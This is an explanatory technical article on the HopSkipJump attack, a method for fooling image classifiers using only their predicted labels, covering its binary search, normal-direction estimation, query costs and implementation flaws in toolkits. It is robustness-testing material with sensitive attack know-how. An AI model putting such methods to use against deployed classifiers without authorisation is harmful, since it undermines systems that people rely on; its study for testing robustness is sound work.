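# The HopSkipJump attack: crafting adversarial examples from predicted labels alone

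## What an attacker who sees only labels is trying to do

HopSkipJump is an algorithm for finding adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that a classifier gives them a wrong label. It submits inputs to the classifier, reads the predicted class for each, and uses only those labels to work toward an input that is very close to the original but still gets the wrong class. Researchers run it mostly on image classifiers to test their robustness. The smaller the change needed to fool a model, the less robust the model is.

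Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2020) presented *HopSkipJumpAttack* at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. The preprint dates from April 2019, and an earlier version of it called the attack Boundary Attack++, so older papers and code may use that name. Other sources shorten the current name to HSJA. The attack is still regularly used as a benchmark. For example, *Contract And Conquer* (2026), which proposes a rival attack, lists it among the query-efficient benchmarks for attackers who see only labels.

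### Three levels of access

In the white-box setting, an attacker has full access to a model, including its architecture and weights. The attacker can use backpropagation to compute the gradient, which measures how fast the model's error grows as each pixel changes, and then shift all the pixels in the direction that raises the error fastest. The US standards institute NIST (2025) notes in its taxonomy of attacks that this setting assumes a great deal about the attacker's access, and that the main reason to study it is to test systems against a worst-case adversary.

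With less access, the attacker can only send queries, each of which submits one input to the model and returns one answer. In a score-based attack, the answer includes a confidence score for each class, so the attacker can still estimate the gradient by changing a pixel slightly and measuring how the scores change. The naive method takes two queries for every input value. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) gives a figure of 536,406 queries for a single gradient on a 299×299 colour image. Methods that change all the pixels at once in random directions need far fewer.

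In a hard-label attack, also called a decision-based attack, the target model returns only the predicted class. Ilyas and colleagues gave the example of photo-tagging apps, which label pictures without showing scores. The attacker could train a substitute model, attack it with full access, and hope that the result also fools the target. Mahmood and Rathbun (2021) class such transfer attacks separately in *Back in Black*, a survey of 20 black-box attacks. Transfer attacks do not always fool the target, particularly when the attacker wants one specific wrong label.

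One reason to use a label-only attack even on a model one owns is gradient masking. Some defences make a model's gradient useless but leave the model about as easy to fool as before, so gradient-based attacks fail and the model looks robust. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, demonstrated this on defensive distillation, a training procedure that pushes the output probabilities so near to 0 and 1 that the gradient vanishes. A simple gradient attack failed outright on their distilled networks. Their label-only attack still worked, and on the CIFAR-10 image set the changes it needed were only about one and a half times as long as on the ordinary network. Label-only attacks also work on models that have no gradient. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, used one against gradient-boosted decision trees.

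### The problem in symbols

Suppose the classifier computes a score $F_c(x)$ for each class $c$ and returns the class with the highest score. Let $x^\star$ be the original input, which the classifier labels correctly as $c^\star$. An untargeted attack aims at any wrong label. Its progress depends on the quantity

$$S(x) = \max_{c \neq c^\star} F_c(x) - F_{c^\star}(x),$$

the lead of the best wrong class over the right one. A targeted attack aims at one chosen label $c^\dagger$, and its $S$ is the lead of that class over all the others:

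$$S(x) = F_{c^\dagger}(x) - \max_{c \neq c^\dagger} F_c(x).$$

Suppose a classifier scores an image as 0.6 cat, 0.3 dog and 0.1 fox, and cat is correct. $S$ is then 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3 for the untargeted attack and 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5 for a targeted attack with fox as the target. In both cases the attacker succeeds once $S$ rises above zero.

A hard-label attacker never observes $S$. What one query does reveal is its sign, because the attacker can check whether the returned label meets the goal. This gives the label indicator

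$$\varphi(x) = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } S(x) > 0,\\ -1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The decision boundary is the surface where $S(x) = 0$. With $d(x, x^\star)$ for the distance between two inputs, the attacker's problem is

$$\min_x \; d(x, x^\star) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \varphi(x) = 1.$$

The solution lies at the boundary. If an adversarial point is away from the boundary, the attacker can move slightly closer to $x^\star$ and remain adversarial, so that point is not the closest one. The smallest distance a targeted attack can achieve is never less than the smallest for an untargeted attack on the same input, because any point that gets the chosen wrong label also satisfies the untargeted attack.

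### Two ways to measure a change

HopSkipJump has versions for two distances, L2 and L-infinity. The L2 distance is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each input value. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single value.

In a greyscale image of four pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, brightening one pixel by 0.04 gives an L2 distance and an L-infinity distance of 0.04. Brightening all four by 0.02 gives the same L2 distance, since the square root of 4 × 0.02² is 0.04, but an L-infinity distance of 0.02. The two changes are therefore equally good for an attack that minimises L2, while an attack that minimises L-infinity does better by spreading the change across the pixels.

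L2 figures also depend on the size of the image. Changing every value by the same amount $\varepsilon$ gives an L2 distance of $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$, where the dimension $d$ is the number of input values. A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 values, so changing each by 1/255, one step on the usual pixel scale, gives an L2 distance of about 1.5. On a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, the same distance means a change of about seven steps per value. An L2 result therefore means little without the image size and pixel scale. Some papers also use a different convention. Brendel and colleagues, for instance, report the squared distance divided by the number of values.

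### Why queries are the cost that matters

The attacks below keep shrinking the change to the input as they make more queries. In practice, the attacker wants the smallest change achievable within a limited number of queries. NIST calls reducing the number of queries the primary challenge for attacks without access to the model's internals.

Google Cloud's Vision service allows 1,800 label-detection requests a minute by default, and Google Cloud lists a price of $1.50 per thousand in a pricing example. At those rates, an attack that needs a million queries for one image would take over nine hours and cost about $1,500. An attack that used all 25,000 queries per image that Chen and colleagues allowed in their experiments would take about 14 minutes and cost less than $40. A tester who owns the model avoids these fees but needs computing time for every image. At a million queries each, a thousand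 test images would require a billion runs of the model.

### Why labels are hard to work with

Away from the boundary, $\varphi$ is flat. Suppose an attacker there brightens one pixel by a thousandth. With scores, $S$ changes slightly, and the size of the change gives the slope for that pixel. With labels, $\varphi$ stays at −1, and the same happens for every other pixel. The half-million queries that would give a complete gradient from scores therefore give only zeros from labels. Cheng and colleagues plotted the attacker's objective for a small network and showed that it is a continuous surface when computed from scores but a set of flat steps when computed from labels. Gradient methods cannot descend such steps, and blind search is impractical with thousands of input values.

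A short random displacement from a point on the boundary can land on either side, and the label shows which. A label of +1 means the displacement pointed at least partly into the adversarial region, and −1 means it pointed out of it. The attacker could not have guessed this beforehand, so each query provides new information about direction. Away from the boundary, a small displacement predictably leaves the label unchanged, so the query is wasted. A good hard-label attack depends largely on querying where the label is uncertain and using every label it receives.

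### What the earlier attacks wasted

Brendel and colleagues built the Boundary Attack, the first hard-label attack that worked on large image classifiers. It starts from an image that is already adversarial (random noise will usually do for an untargeted attack) and takes a random walk along the boundary. At each step it moves sideways in a random direction, staying at the same distance from the original image, and checks the label. If the new point is still adversarial, it tries a small move toward the original and checks again. It discards any move that fails its check. The attack adjusts its step length so that about half of the sideways moves pass.

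The Boundary Attack wastes information by using the discarded half of its moves only to adjust its step lengths. When a short move in one direction leaves the adversarial region, the boundary nearby is usually flat enough that the opposite move would have stayed inside, so a failed move gives as much information about direction as a successful one. The attack also draws each new direction without using the directions of past successes. It needed about 1.2 million queries per image to converge on ResNet-50, a standard image network. Carlini and Wagner's attack, a strong white-box method, needed 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes through the network.

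Ilyas and colleagues took another approach, which later papers call the Limited Attack. It creates a substitute for the missing scores by adding slight random noise to 50 copies of an image and measuring how often the classifier gives them the target label. Noise changes the label less often when the image is deep inside the target region than when it is near the edge, so this frequency behaves somewhat like a confidence score. The attack then uses this substitute in a gradient estimator designed for real scores.

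That estimator needs the proxy at 50 different points, with 50 labels for each, so one gradient estimate takes 2,500 labels. The attack averages each group of 50 labels, ignoring which noise produced which label, and so discards the information each label carried about direction. Targeted attacks on an ImageNet classifier succeeded for 90% of 100 images, with a median of 2.7 million queries. When the attacker could also see the score of the top class, a closely related attack by the same researchers needed a median of about 50,000. The difference gives a rough idea of how many more queries this approach needs without that score.

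The Opt Attack of Cheng and colleagues replaces the flat objective with a smooth one by searching over directions from $x^\star$ rather than over images. Its objective is the distance one must travel in a given direction before the label changes. That distance usually varies smoothly with direction, so an attacker who can measure it can estimate its slope and turn toward directions in which the boundary is nearer. On ImageNet, after about 125,000 queries per image, this brought the average L2 distance down to 4.7, compared with 6.0 for the Boundary Attack.

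Each distance measurement is a binary search along a ray that takes tens of queries, and the attack averages over 20 random directions for every slope estimate. Most of that precision is unnecessary, because an attacker can tell whether a slightly turned direction is better by moving the old distance along it and checking one label. *Sign-OPT* (Cheng, Singh and colleagues, 2019), largely from the same group, made this change a few months after HopSkipJump appeared and reported needing 5 to 10 times fewer queries than the earlier attacks it tested.

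### One iteration of HopSkipJump

Like the Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump stays near the boundary, but it replaces the random walk with steps in an estimated direction. Each iteration starts from an adversarial input that is still too far from the original. The attack first runs a binary search along the straight line between the two until it finds a point almost on the boundary. It then queries the model at a batch of nearby points, each displaced by a short random vector, and combines all their labels, including those of non-adversarial points, to estimate the normal direction, which is perpendicular to the boundary. It steps along this direction into the adversarial region, halving the step if the new point is not adversarial. Finally, it searches back toward the original from the new point.

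The step usually leads away from the original, $x^\star$, but it helps the attack end up closer. Suppose the boundary is a flat wall whose nearest point is 3 units from $x^\star$, and the attack has reached a point on the wall 5 units from $x^\star$. It steps 3 units straight out from the wall, on the far side from $x^\star$, and then heads directly for $x^\star$. This path crosses the wall about 3.6 units from $x^\star$, and the next iteration starts there.

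## Finding a starting point and searching for the boundary

The first iteration must start from an adversarial input. The classifier labels $x^\star$ correctly, so the attack uses its first queries to find another point where $\varphi = +1$.

An untargeted run can start from random noise, as the Boundary Attack does. Chen and colleagues blended $x^\star$ with an image whose values were drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and gradually raised the weight of the noise until the label changed. They took this procedure from Foolbox, a Python toolkit of attacks, whose current version allows for 1,000 noise images and 1,000 blending steps. MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.attacks.black.hop_skip_jump_attack* (2019) uses fewer queries. It draws pure noise until the label is wrong, then finds a suitable blend by repeated halving, which takes ten queries.

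Blending matters because pure noise is far from any image. The expected squared difference between a uniform random value and a pixel is at least 1/12, so the L2 distance is typically at least $\sqrt{d/12}$. That comes to 16 for a CIFAR-10 image and 112 for a 224×224 colour image. If a blend with 10% noise is enough to change the label, the attack on the larger image starts at a distance of about 11 instead.

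A targeted run starts from a real image of the target class, which Chen and colleagues drew at random from the test set. Section IV-D of their paper mistakenly assigns the target-class image to the untargeted attack and the blended noise to the targeted one. The description of the experiments in Section V-A is correct.

### The binary search, step by step

The attack now has a point on each side of the decision boundary, so the boundary must cross the straight line between them. Let $\tilde{x}$ be the adversarial point, and let $\alpha$ be its weight in the blend

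$$x(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,x^\star + \alpha\,\tilde{x}.$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the blend is the original, and at $\alpha = 1$ it is the adversarial point. Its L2 distance from $x^\star$ is $\alpha$ times the distance of $\tilde{x}$, so a smaller $\alpha$ is better for the attacker. The search runs as follows:

1. Set a lower end $\alpha_l = 0$ and an upper end $\alpha_u = 1$.
2. Query the blend at the midpoint, $\alpha_m = (\alpha_l + \alpha_u)/2$.
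3. If $\varphi = +1$ there, move the upper end to $\alpha_m$. Otherwise move the lower end to $\alpha_m$.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the interval is no wider than the search threshold $\theta$, then return $x(\alpha_u)$.

Suppose $\tilde{x}$ is 16 units from $x^\star$ and the boundary crosses the line between them at $\alpha = 0.3$, which is 4.8 units from $x^\star$. The first midpoint, 0.5, is adversarial, so it becomes the upper end of the interval. The next midpoint, 0.25, is not adversarial, so it becomes the lower end. The midpoints 0.375 and 0.3125 are both adversarial. After four queries the crossing lies between 0.25 and 0.3125, and each further query halves that interval.

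The search returns the upper end of the interval rather than the midpoint because the upper end is adversarial at every stage. The attacker therefore always has a working adversarial example and can stop after any search. But the returned point lies slightly beyond the boundary, by at most $\theta$ times the distance between $\tilde{x}$ and $x^\star$ along the line.

The paper uses $\alpha$ in two opposite ways. Equation (6) writes the blend as $\alpha x^\star + (1-\alpha)x$, so $\alpha$ is the weight of the original. Algorithm 1, the binary search, works only if $\alpha$ is the weight of the adversarial point, as above. If the algorithm used Equation (6) and the line crossed the boundary only once, the search would end back at $\tilde{x}$ when the first midpoint was adversarial and return $x^\star$ when it was not. The MindSpore code and Holistic AI's *Source code for holisticai.robustness.attackers.classification.hop_skip_jump*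 both use $\alpha$ as the weight of the adversarial point.

Chen and colleagues also end the run with one last binary search, so that the final output lies at the boundary. Holistic AI's version omits this search and returns the point that the last outward step reached. At its default of 50 iterations, that step can be up to 14% as long as the distance to $x^\star$, so the reported distance can be up to 14% too large.

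The search relies on the same input always getting the same label. It also finds only one crossing, which may not be the nearest. Suppose the blend is adversarial for $\alpha$ between 0.2 and 0.3, and again above 0.6. The first midpoint, 0.5, is not adversarial, so the search discards everything below it and ends at 0.6, three times as far from $x^\star$ as the crossing at 0.2. Raising the noise gradually from $x^\star$, as in the untargeted start, would find the nearer crossing, but it can take hundreds of queries. HopSkipJump uses binary search despite this risk because each later iteration searches along a new line.

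### What the search costs

After $n$ queries the interval has width $2^{-n}$, so the search ends at the first $n$ for which $2^{-n} \le \theta$. For the L2 attack Chen and colleagues set $\theta = d^{-3/2}$, which keeps the leftover gap small compared with the probe radius in the next step. The number of queries is then

$$n = \left\lceil \tfrac{3}{2}\log_2 d \right\rceil.$$

For CIFAR-10, with $d = 3{,}072$, this gives 18 queries. For a 224×224 ImageNet image, with $d = 150{,}528$, it gives 26. The larger image has 49 times as many values but needs only eight more queries per search.

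The boundary searches take about 5% of the queries in a run of 25,000. The first iteration uses 100 probes to estimate the normal direction, and the number of probes grows with the square root of the iteration count, so the run has about 50 iterations. At 26 queries per search, that makes about 1,300 queries. Loosening $\theta$ therefore saves very few queries.

### How the starting point shapes the result

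The starting point determines the first line searched, and therefore where on the boundary the attack begins. Because HopSkipJump then improves its position locally, it can get stuck in a local minimum, a boundary point closer to $x^\star$ than its neighbours but farther than some other part of the boundary. At such a point the normal direction points directly away from $x^\star$, so the attack steps out and searches back along the same line, returning to the same point.

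Chen and colleagues noted that targeted attacks may end in a bad local minimum because they start from an arbitrary image of the target class. They gave this as one reason why targeted attacks need more queries, along with the harder goal, and left better starting methods to future work.

Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2021), in *RamBoAttack*, tested the idea systematically on CIFAR-10. They ran targeted attacks on many pairs of original and starting images, and called a pair a hard case if the L2 distance was still at least 0.9 after 50,000 queries. For comparison, Chen and colleagues reached a median of about 0.2 on the same dataset with 20,000 queries, though against different networks. In one hard case, where the attack had to turn a car into a dog, HopSkipJump made no further progress even at 100,000 queries. Vo and colleagues then took 100 originals from their hard cases and tried ten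 starting images for each. The final distance depended heavily on the starting image.

The researchers also built a two-dimensional example with a curved boundary that has both a local and a global minimum. From one fixed starting point, HopSkipJump reached the global minimum in 2.5% of 100,000 runs, while the Boundary Attack and Sign-OPT never reached it. When the researchers moved the starting point, all three attacks could find it. The example shows that repeating a run from the same start may not help, but the 2.5% figure is specific to this curve and can't be used to estimate how often real runs get stuck.

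The CIFAR-10 result matters more for judging robustness. Vo and colleagues' method, RamBoAttack, switches to altering small square blocks of the image once progress stalls. It left about a tenth as many hard cases as HopSkipJump at distance thresholds from 0.9 to 1.1, so HopSkipJump had missed a closer adversarial example in most of its hard cases. A median can hide such cases, so Vo and colleagues also reported the mean distance.

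One remedy is to compare many starting images before the main attack begins. *CGBA* (Reza, Rahmati and colleagues, 2023), another hard-label attack, takes $K$ images of the target class and measures the distance to the boundary in the direction of the first image. For each remaining image, it makes one query in that image's direction at the shortest distance found so far. It drops the image if the queried point is not adversarial, and otherwise runs a binary search to find the new, shorter distance.

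This takes far fewer queries than searching in every direction. With 50 candidates in random order, the best distance should improve only three or four times after the first search. At 26 queries per search, the whole selection takes roughly 170 queries, compared with 1,300 for 50 full searches. On three ImageNet classifiers, *CGBA* found a much better first boundary point with 50 candidates than with one, and its targeted attacks performed notably better over 20,000 queries. The paper shows the gain only as curves and measures it on its own attack, but the selection happens before the attack begins, so it would work equally well with HopSkipJump.

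An attack that starts close to the original image can still end in a local minimum. Vo and colleagues found no way to recognise a good starting image in advance, and in one of their examples the image that worked better for the Boundary Attack worked worse for HopSkipJump. If the budget allows, a tester can run the full attack from several starting points and keep the smallest perturbation found for each image. A comparison of two attacks should give both the same starting images, as Chen and colleagues did in their experiments.

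The search can also start in a direction taken from known adversarial examples. In *Initializing Hard-Label Black-Box Adversarial Attacks Using Known Perturbations*, Mathur started Sign-OPT along changes that had already fooled the model on other images, instead of along random directions. This significantly reduced the initial distance on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

*GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) is a targeted L-infinity attack that centres on finding a starting point. It takes one or more reference images of the target class and makes varied copies by adding noise, rotating, cropping or changing the colours. For each copy, it records only whether each value is higher or lower than in the original image, then moves all the original's values by the same amount in those directions. One query checks whether the resulting point has the target label. Once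 a candidate passes, a separate procedure refines it.

On ImageNet, the share of GuidedRay attacks that succeeded within 5,000 queries rose from 40% with one reference to 77% with 30. HopSkipJump, with one reference, succeeded on 36%. GuidedRay's improvement is good evidence that the choice of start matters, but HopSkipJump would not necessarily gain as much from more references. Because GuidedRay discards the size of each difference, its path does not pass through the reference image and can miss the target class. With one reference, it found no usable direction for 58% of ImageNet images, even with 10,000 queries. HopSkipJump moves along the straight line to the reference, which has the target label by construction, so it always has a starting point.

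### When a run fails to start

That advantage disappears if the software starts a targeted run from noise. According to a comment in Perceptron Robustness Benchmark's *Source code for perceptron.benchmarks.blended_noise*, noise images tend to fall into the same class, so an untargeted attack may need very many draws if the original belongs to that class. The odds are far worse for a targeted attack. Even if noise images were spread evenly over 1,000 classes, 100 draws would include one in the target class less than 10% of the time.

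Using real images of other classes works little better. Yuan and colleagues took directions from random images outside the target class and tested 200 step lengths along each. On CIFAR-10, 21% of the directions reached the target class at some point, compared with 0.5% on ImageNet.

Holistic AI's code nevertheless starts targeted runs from noise unless the user supplies a starting image that the model assigns to the target class. It tries 100 noise images by default, and if none gets the target label, it returns the original input with no warning. MindSpore's code stops after about 1,000 draws, logs a message and marks the result as a failure. According to Foolbox's *FAQ*, the older version 2.3 returned no image and an infinite distance.

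If the attack returns the original image when a run fails to start, a robustness test can make the model look more or less robust than it is. Suppose 60 of 100 targeted runs fail to start and the other 40 succeed. A tester who counts wrong labels will report that the model resisted 60% of attacks, because it still labels the 60 returned originals correctly. If the tester uses the median distance instead, the result will be zero, because more than half the outputs are identical to their originals, and the tester will conclude that the model has no robustness.

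Against a robust model, the attack still finds an adversarial example, but it is far from the original input and takes the full query budget. After a failed start, the attack returns the input unchanged, with a label that does not meet the attacker's goal, and the query count stops at about the number of noise draws. The label distinguishes this failure from an ordinary model error, where the distance is also zero because the model already gave the original the wrong label the attacker wanted.

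A targeted run needs a starting image that the model itself assigns to the target class. One query before the run can confirm this, and it is worth making because the binary search never checks its starting point. If $\tilde{x}$ is not adversarial and no midpoint is either, the lower end of the search interval moves toward 1 and the search returns $\tilde{x}$ as though it were a boundary point. Foolbox's DatasetAttack automates the choice of image by drawing from a dataset until every input has a starting point.

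## Estimating the boundary's normal direction from random probes

The binary search leaves the attack at a point $x$ almost exactly on the decision boundary. The attack now uses a batch of random probes to estimate the normal direction at $x$, which is also the direction of the hidden gradient $\nabla S(x)$. Chen and colleagues define the estimate as

$$g = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\varphi(x+\delta u_b)\,u_b,$$

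where $B$ is the batch size, $\delta$ is the probe radius and each $u_b$ is a random vector of length 1. For the L2 attack, the computation goes as follows:

1. For each probe, draw $d$ independent, normally distributed numbers and divide them by the length of the vector they form. The resulting $u_b$ is equally likely to point in any direction (it is uniform on the unit sphere).
2. Query the model at $x+\delta u_b$ and convert the answer to +1 or −1.
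3. Keep $u_b$ if the label is +1, and reverse it if the label is −1.
4. Average the $B$ vectors and rescale the average to length 1.

The full attack also subtracts the batch's average label from each label, which helps when $x$ is slightly off the boundary.

One estimate takes $B$ queries, which the attacker can send all at once because no probe depends on the answer to another. In the Boundary Attack, the attacker needs each answer before choosing the next point, so the same number of queries takes longer than in HopSkipJump.

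Later attacks have kept this estimate. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Khine, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses it to search the compressed representation inside an autoencoder, but skips the rescaling in step 1. Skipping it makes little difference in high dimensions, where the length of a normally distributed vector hardly varies (typically by about 1.3% with 3,072 values).

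The vector in the average should match the displacement that the model received. In *QEBA*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2020) attacked online face-recognition services, which accept only 8-bit images, so rounding changed every probe. They therefore rounded each probe themselves before sending it, and multiplied its label by the rounded displacement instead of the original.

### A worked example in two dimensions

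Suppose the boundary is a horizontal line through $x$ and the adversarial region lies above it. The true normal direction is then $(0, 1)$. The attacker doesn't know this and sends four probes:

| Direction of probe | Label | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|
| (0.60, 0.80) | +1 | (0.60, 0.80) |
| (0.96, 0.28) | +1 | (0.96, 0.28) |
| (0.80, −0.60) | −1 | (−0.80, 0.60) |
| (−0.28, −0.96) | −1 | (0.28, 0.96) |

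The average of the contributions is (0.26, 0.66), which points 21.5° away from the true normal. The usual measure of accuracy is the cosine of this angle, which is 0.93 here. A cosine of 1 means the estimated direction is exactly right, and 0 means it is perpendicular to the true normal.

All four vertical components are positive, because the reversal turns every downward probe into an upward one. The horizontal components have mixed signs, so they partly cancel in the average. With more probes they would cancel further, and the average would point closer to vertical.

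Without the two failed probes, the attacker would average only the two successes and get (0.78, 0.54), which is 55° from the normal.

### Why the average points along the normal

The same reasoning works in any number of dimensions if the boundary is flat. Let $v$ be the unit normal, pointing into the adversarial region. Any probe direction splits into a part along $v$ and a sideways part $s$ that runs parallel to the boundary:

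$$u = u_1 v + s.$$

The sideways part has no effect on the label, because moving parallel to a flat boundary never crosses it. The label is therefore the sign of $u_1$, and the probe contributes

$$\varphi u = |u_1|\,v + \operatorname{sign}(u_1)\,s.$$

For every direction $u_1 v + s$ there is a mirror image $u_1 v - s$, which is equally likely and gets the same label. The sideways parts of such a pair cancel, so the expected contribution is

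$$\mathbb{E}[\varphi u] = \mathbb{E}|u_1|\;v.$$

This points exactly along the normal. Its length is

$$\mathbb{E}|u_1| = \frac{\Gamma(d/2)}{\sqrt{\pi}\,\Gamma\!\left(\frac{d+1}{2}\right)} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi d}},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The approximation has a simple explanation. The squares of the $d$ components of a unit vector add up to 1, so a typical component has a size of about $1/\sqrt{d}$. Each component is also nearly normally distributed, and the average absolute value of a normal variable is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.8, times its standard deviation.

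In two dimensions the exact length is 0.64, close to the 0.66 in the example. It falls to 0.0144 for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.0021 for a 224×224 colour image. In high dimensions, nearly all of a random displacement runs parallel to the boundary, so each probe adds a tiny amount in the right direction and almost a full unit of noise.

The length of the average also doesn't measure how steep $S$ is. Doubling every value of $S$ would double its gradient but leave every label unchanged. An attacker can therefore use labels to estimate the gradient's direction but not its size. The direction is enough for an attack that chooses its step size separately.

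### When the boundary curves

On a curved boundary, a probe that points slightly into the adversarial region can still land outside it. Theorem 2 of Chen and colleagues limits the resulting error. It assumes that $x$ is exactly on the boundary and that the gradient of $S$ changes at a limited rate nearby: between any two points, it changes by at most $L$ times the distance between them. Then

$$\cos\angle\big(\mathbb{E}[g],\,\nabla S(x)\big) \;\ge\; 1-\frac{9L^2\delta^2d^2}{8\,\|\nabla S(x)\|_2^2}.$$

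The proof separates the probes whose labels are certain from those whose labels curvature could change:

1. Since $S(x)=0$, a Taylor expansion gives $S(x+\delta u) = \delta\,\nabla S(x)^{T}u$ plus a curvature term of size at most $\tfrac12 L\delta^2$.
2. If $\nabla S(x)^{T}u$ is greater than $\tfrac12 L\delta$, the curvature term is too small to change the sign of $S$, and the label must be +1. If it is less than $-\tfrac12 L\delta$, the label must be −1. These directions form two caps on the unit sphere, one around the normal and one opposite it.
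3. Between the caps is a thin band around the sphere's equator, where curvature can decide the label. Let $p$ be the probability that a random probe falls in this band.
4. Even if the labels in the band are as misleading as possible, they move the expected estimate by at most $3p$ from its flat-boundary value, $\mathbb{E}|u_1|\,v$. A small relative error $\varepsilon$ lowers the cosine by at most about $\varepsilon^2/2$, so the loss is about $\tfrac12\left(3p/\mathbb{E}|u_1|\right)^2$.
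5. The ratio $p/\mathbb{E}|u_1|$ is at most $(d-1)L\delta/(2\|\nabla S(x)\|_2)$. Substituting this gives the bound with $(d-1)^2$, which the theorem rounds up to $d^2$.

The dimension $d$ affects the last step in two ways. As $d$ grows, random directions concentrate near the equator, so a band of fixed thickness contains more of them. The expected size of each probe's useful component, $\mathbb{E}|u_1|$, also shrinks.

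The ratio $L\delta/\|\nabla S(x)\|_2$ is the largest relative change in the gradient that the assumption allows within one probe radius. The bound is strict: for a CIFAR-10 image, the theorem guarantees a cosine of 0.99 only if this ratio is below about 0.003%. The attacker cannot check the condition, because $L$ and the gradient are both hidden, but can make it easier to meet by choosing a smaller $\delta$. This is why the attack reduces the probe radius as the dimension grows.

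*Progressive-Scale Boundary Blackbox Attack via Projective Gradient Estimation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) improved the constant from 9/8 to 1/2, which allows a probe radius 1.5 times as large for the same guarantee. The dependence on $\delta$ and $d$ stayed the same.

Both bounds describe a worst case, and a smooth boundary causes less error. Close to $x$, it bends like a bowl or a saddle, by nearly the same amount in opposite directions, so a probe and its mirror image still tend to get the same label and their sideways parts cancel. This bending mainly changes how many probes get each label.

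The theorem's assumption can also fail outright. If two wrong classes tie for the highest score at $x$, the boundary of an untargeted attack can have a corner there, with no single normal direction. The estimate then averages over the surfaces that meet at the corner.

### What "asymptotically unbiased" means

As $\delta$ shrinks to zero, the bound in Theorem 2 approaches 1, so Chen and colleagues call the estimate asymptotically unbiased. The term describes the expected estimate, which is the average over infinitely many probes, and the theorem does not include the batch size $B$. A real batch might have 100 probes, and its direction can be far from that average however small $\delta$ is.

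Zhang and colleagues point out this gap and give what they believe is the first bound for a single batch. It holds with probability $1-p$, where $p$ is now the chance of failure that the attacker accepts. For HopSkipJump's estimator, the sampling error in the bound is proportional to $d^2\ln(d/p)/B$. The bound is therefore useful only for batches of at least on the order of $d^2$ probes. That is over nine million for a CIFAR-10 image, so the bound is far too cautious for choosing a batch size.

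### How accurate one batch is

A direct calculation for a flat boundary is much more useful. Every probe contributes a positive amount along the normal, so the average in that direction stays near $\sqrt{2/(\pi d)}$ for any batch size. The sideways parts have lengths close to 1 and point in random directions, so the sum of $B$ of them has length about $\sqrt{B}$, and their average has length about $1/\sqrt{B}$.

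These two parts are at right angles, and the estimate is the hypotenuse of the triangle they form. The cosine of its angle to the normal is therefore

$$\cos \approx \frac{\sqrt{2/(\pi d)}}{\sqrt{2/(\pi d)+1/B}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\dfrac{\pi d}{2B}}}.$$

HopSkipJump's first batch has 100 probes. By this formula, the cosine is about 0.14 for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.02 for a 224×224 ImageNet image, so the estimates are 82° and 89° away from the true normal. The cosine typically varies by only about 8% from one random batch to the next, or from roughly 0.13 to 0.15 on CIFAR-10.

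A single random direction typically has a cosine with the normal of about 0.018 in magnitude on CIFAR-10 and 0.0026 on ImageNet. Half the time the cosine is negative, so the direction points out of the adversarial region. The estimate from 100 probes is about eight times better aligned on both datasets. On a flat boundary it also always points into that region, because every probe's contribution along the normal is positive.

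Solving the formula for $B$ gives the number of probes needed to reach a chosen cosine $c$:

$$B \approx \frac{\pi d}{2}\cdot\frac{c^2}{1-c^2}.$$

| Cosine | Angle from the normal | Probes for CIFAR-10 | Probes for ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 84° | 49 | 2,400 |
| 0.2 | 78° | 200 | 9,900 |
| 0.5 | 60° | 1,600 | 79,000 |
| 0.9 | 26° | 21,000 | 1,000,000 |

While the cosine is small, doubling it takes about four times as many probes, so an accurate estimate takes too many queries on large images. Even if an attacker used an entire query budget of 25,000 on one estimate for an ImageNet image, the cosine would be only 0.31. HopSkipJump instead makes many weak estimates and moves after each one. This works because even a poorly aligned step can take the attack deeper into the adversarial region, which leaves room to move back toward the original image.

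The estimates improve during a run because the batches grow. By the 50th iteration a batch has about 700 probes, and the formula gives a cosine of 0.36 on CIFAR-10 and 0.05 on ImageNet.

### Published figures to compare

In the *QEBA* paper, Li and colleagues give a similar formula for the same estimator with mutually orthogonal probes. As $\delta$ approaches zero, the expected cosine between one batch's estimate and the true normal is $c_d\sqrt{B/d}$, where $c_d$ is between $2/\pi$ and 1. They put this cosine at only around 0.02 for 100 probes on a 224×224 image, which matches the calculation above.

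Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, derived exact values for a version of Sign-OPT with probes at right angles. Sign-OPT estimates the gradient of a different quantity, the distance to the boundary in a given direction, but it also gets one sign from each random probe. For $q$ probes, the mean squared cosine is

$$\mathbb{E}[\gamma^2] = \frac{1}{d}\left(\frac{2}{\pi}(q-1)+1\right).$$

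With 100 probes, the square root of this is 0.144 for CIFAR-10 and 0.021 for ImageNet, almost the same as for HopSkipJump.

HopSkipJump draws its probes independently, so they overlap slightly. This matters little in small batches but wastes queries in large ones. On CIFAR-10, probes at right angles to each other would reach a cosine of 0.5 with about 1,200 queries, a quarter fewer than independent probes need. However, there can be at most $d$ such probes, and even a full set gives an expected cosine of only 0.8, because labels show the sign of each component but not its size.

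*QEBA* also has a bound for a single batch on a curved boundary, again with probes at right angles. Curvature multiplies the flat-boundary cosine by a factor of at least

$$2\left(1-\left(\frac{L\delta}{2\|\nabla S(x)\|_2}\right)^2\right)^{\frac{d-1}{2}}-1.$$

On CIFAR-10, the batch keeps at least half its accuracy as long as the gradient changes by no more than 2.7% within a probe radius, whereas Theorem 2 gives no useful guarantee once the change exceeds 0.03%. Curvature is much less of a problem for a single batch than Theorem 2 alone would suggest, and the small number of probes is probably the more serious limit.

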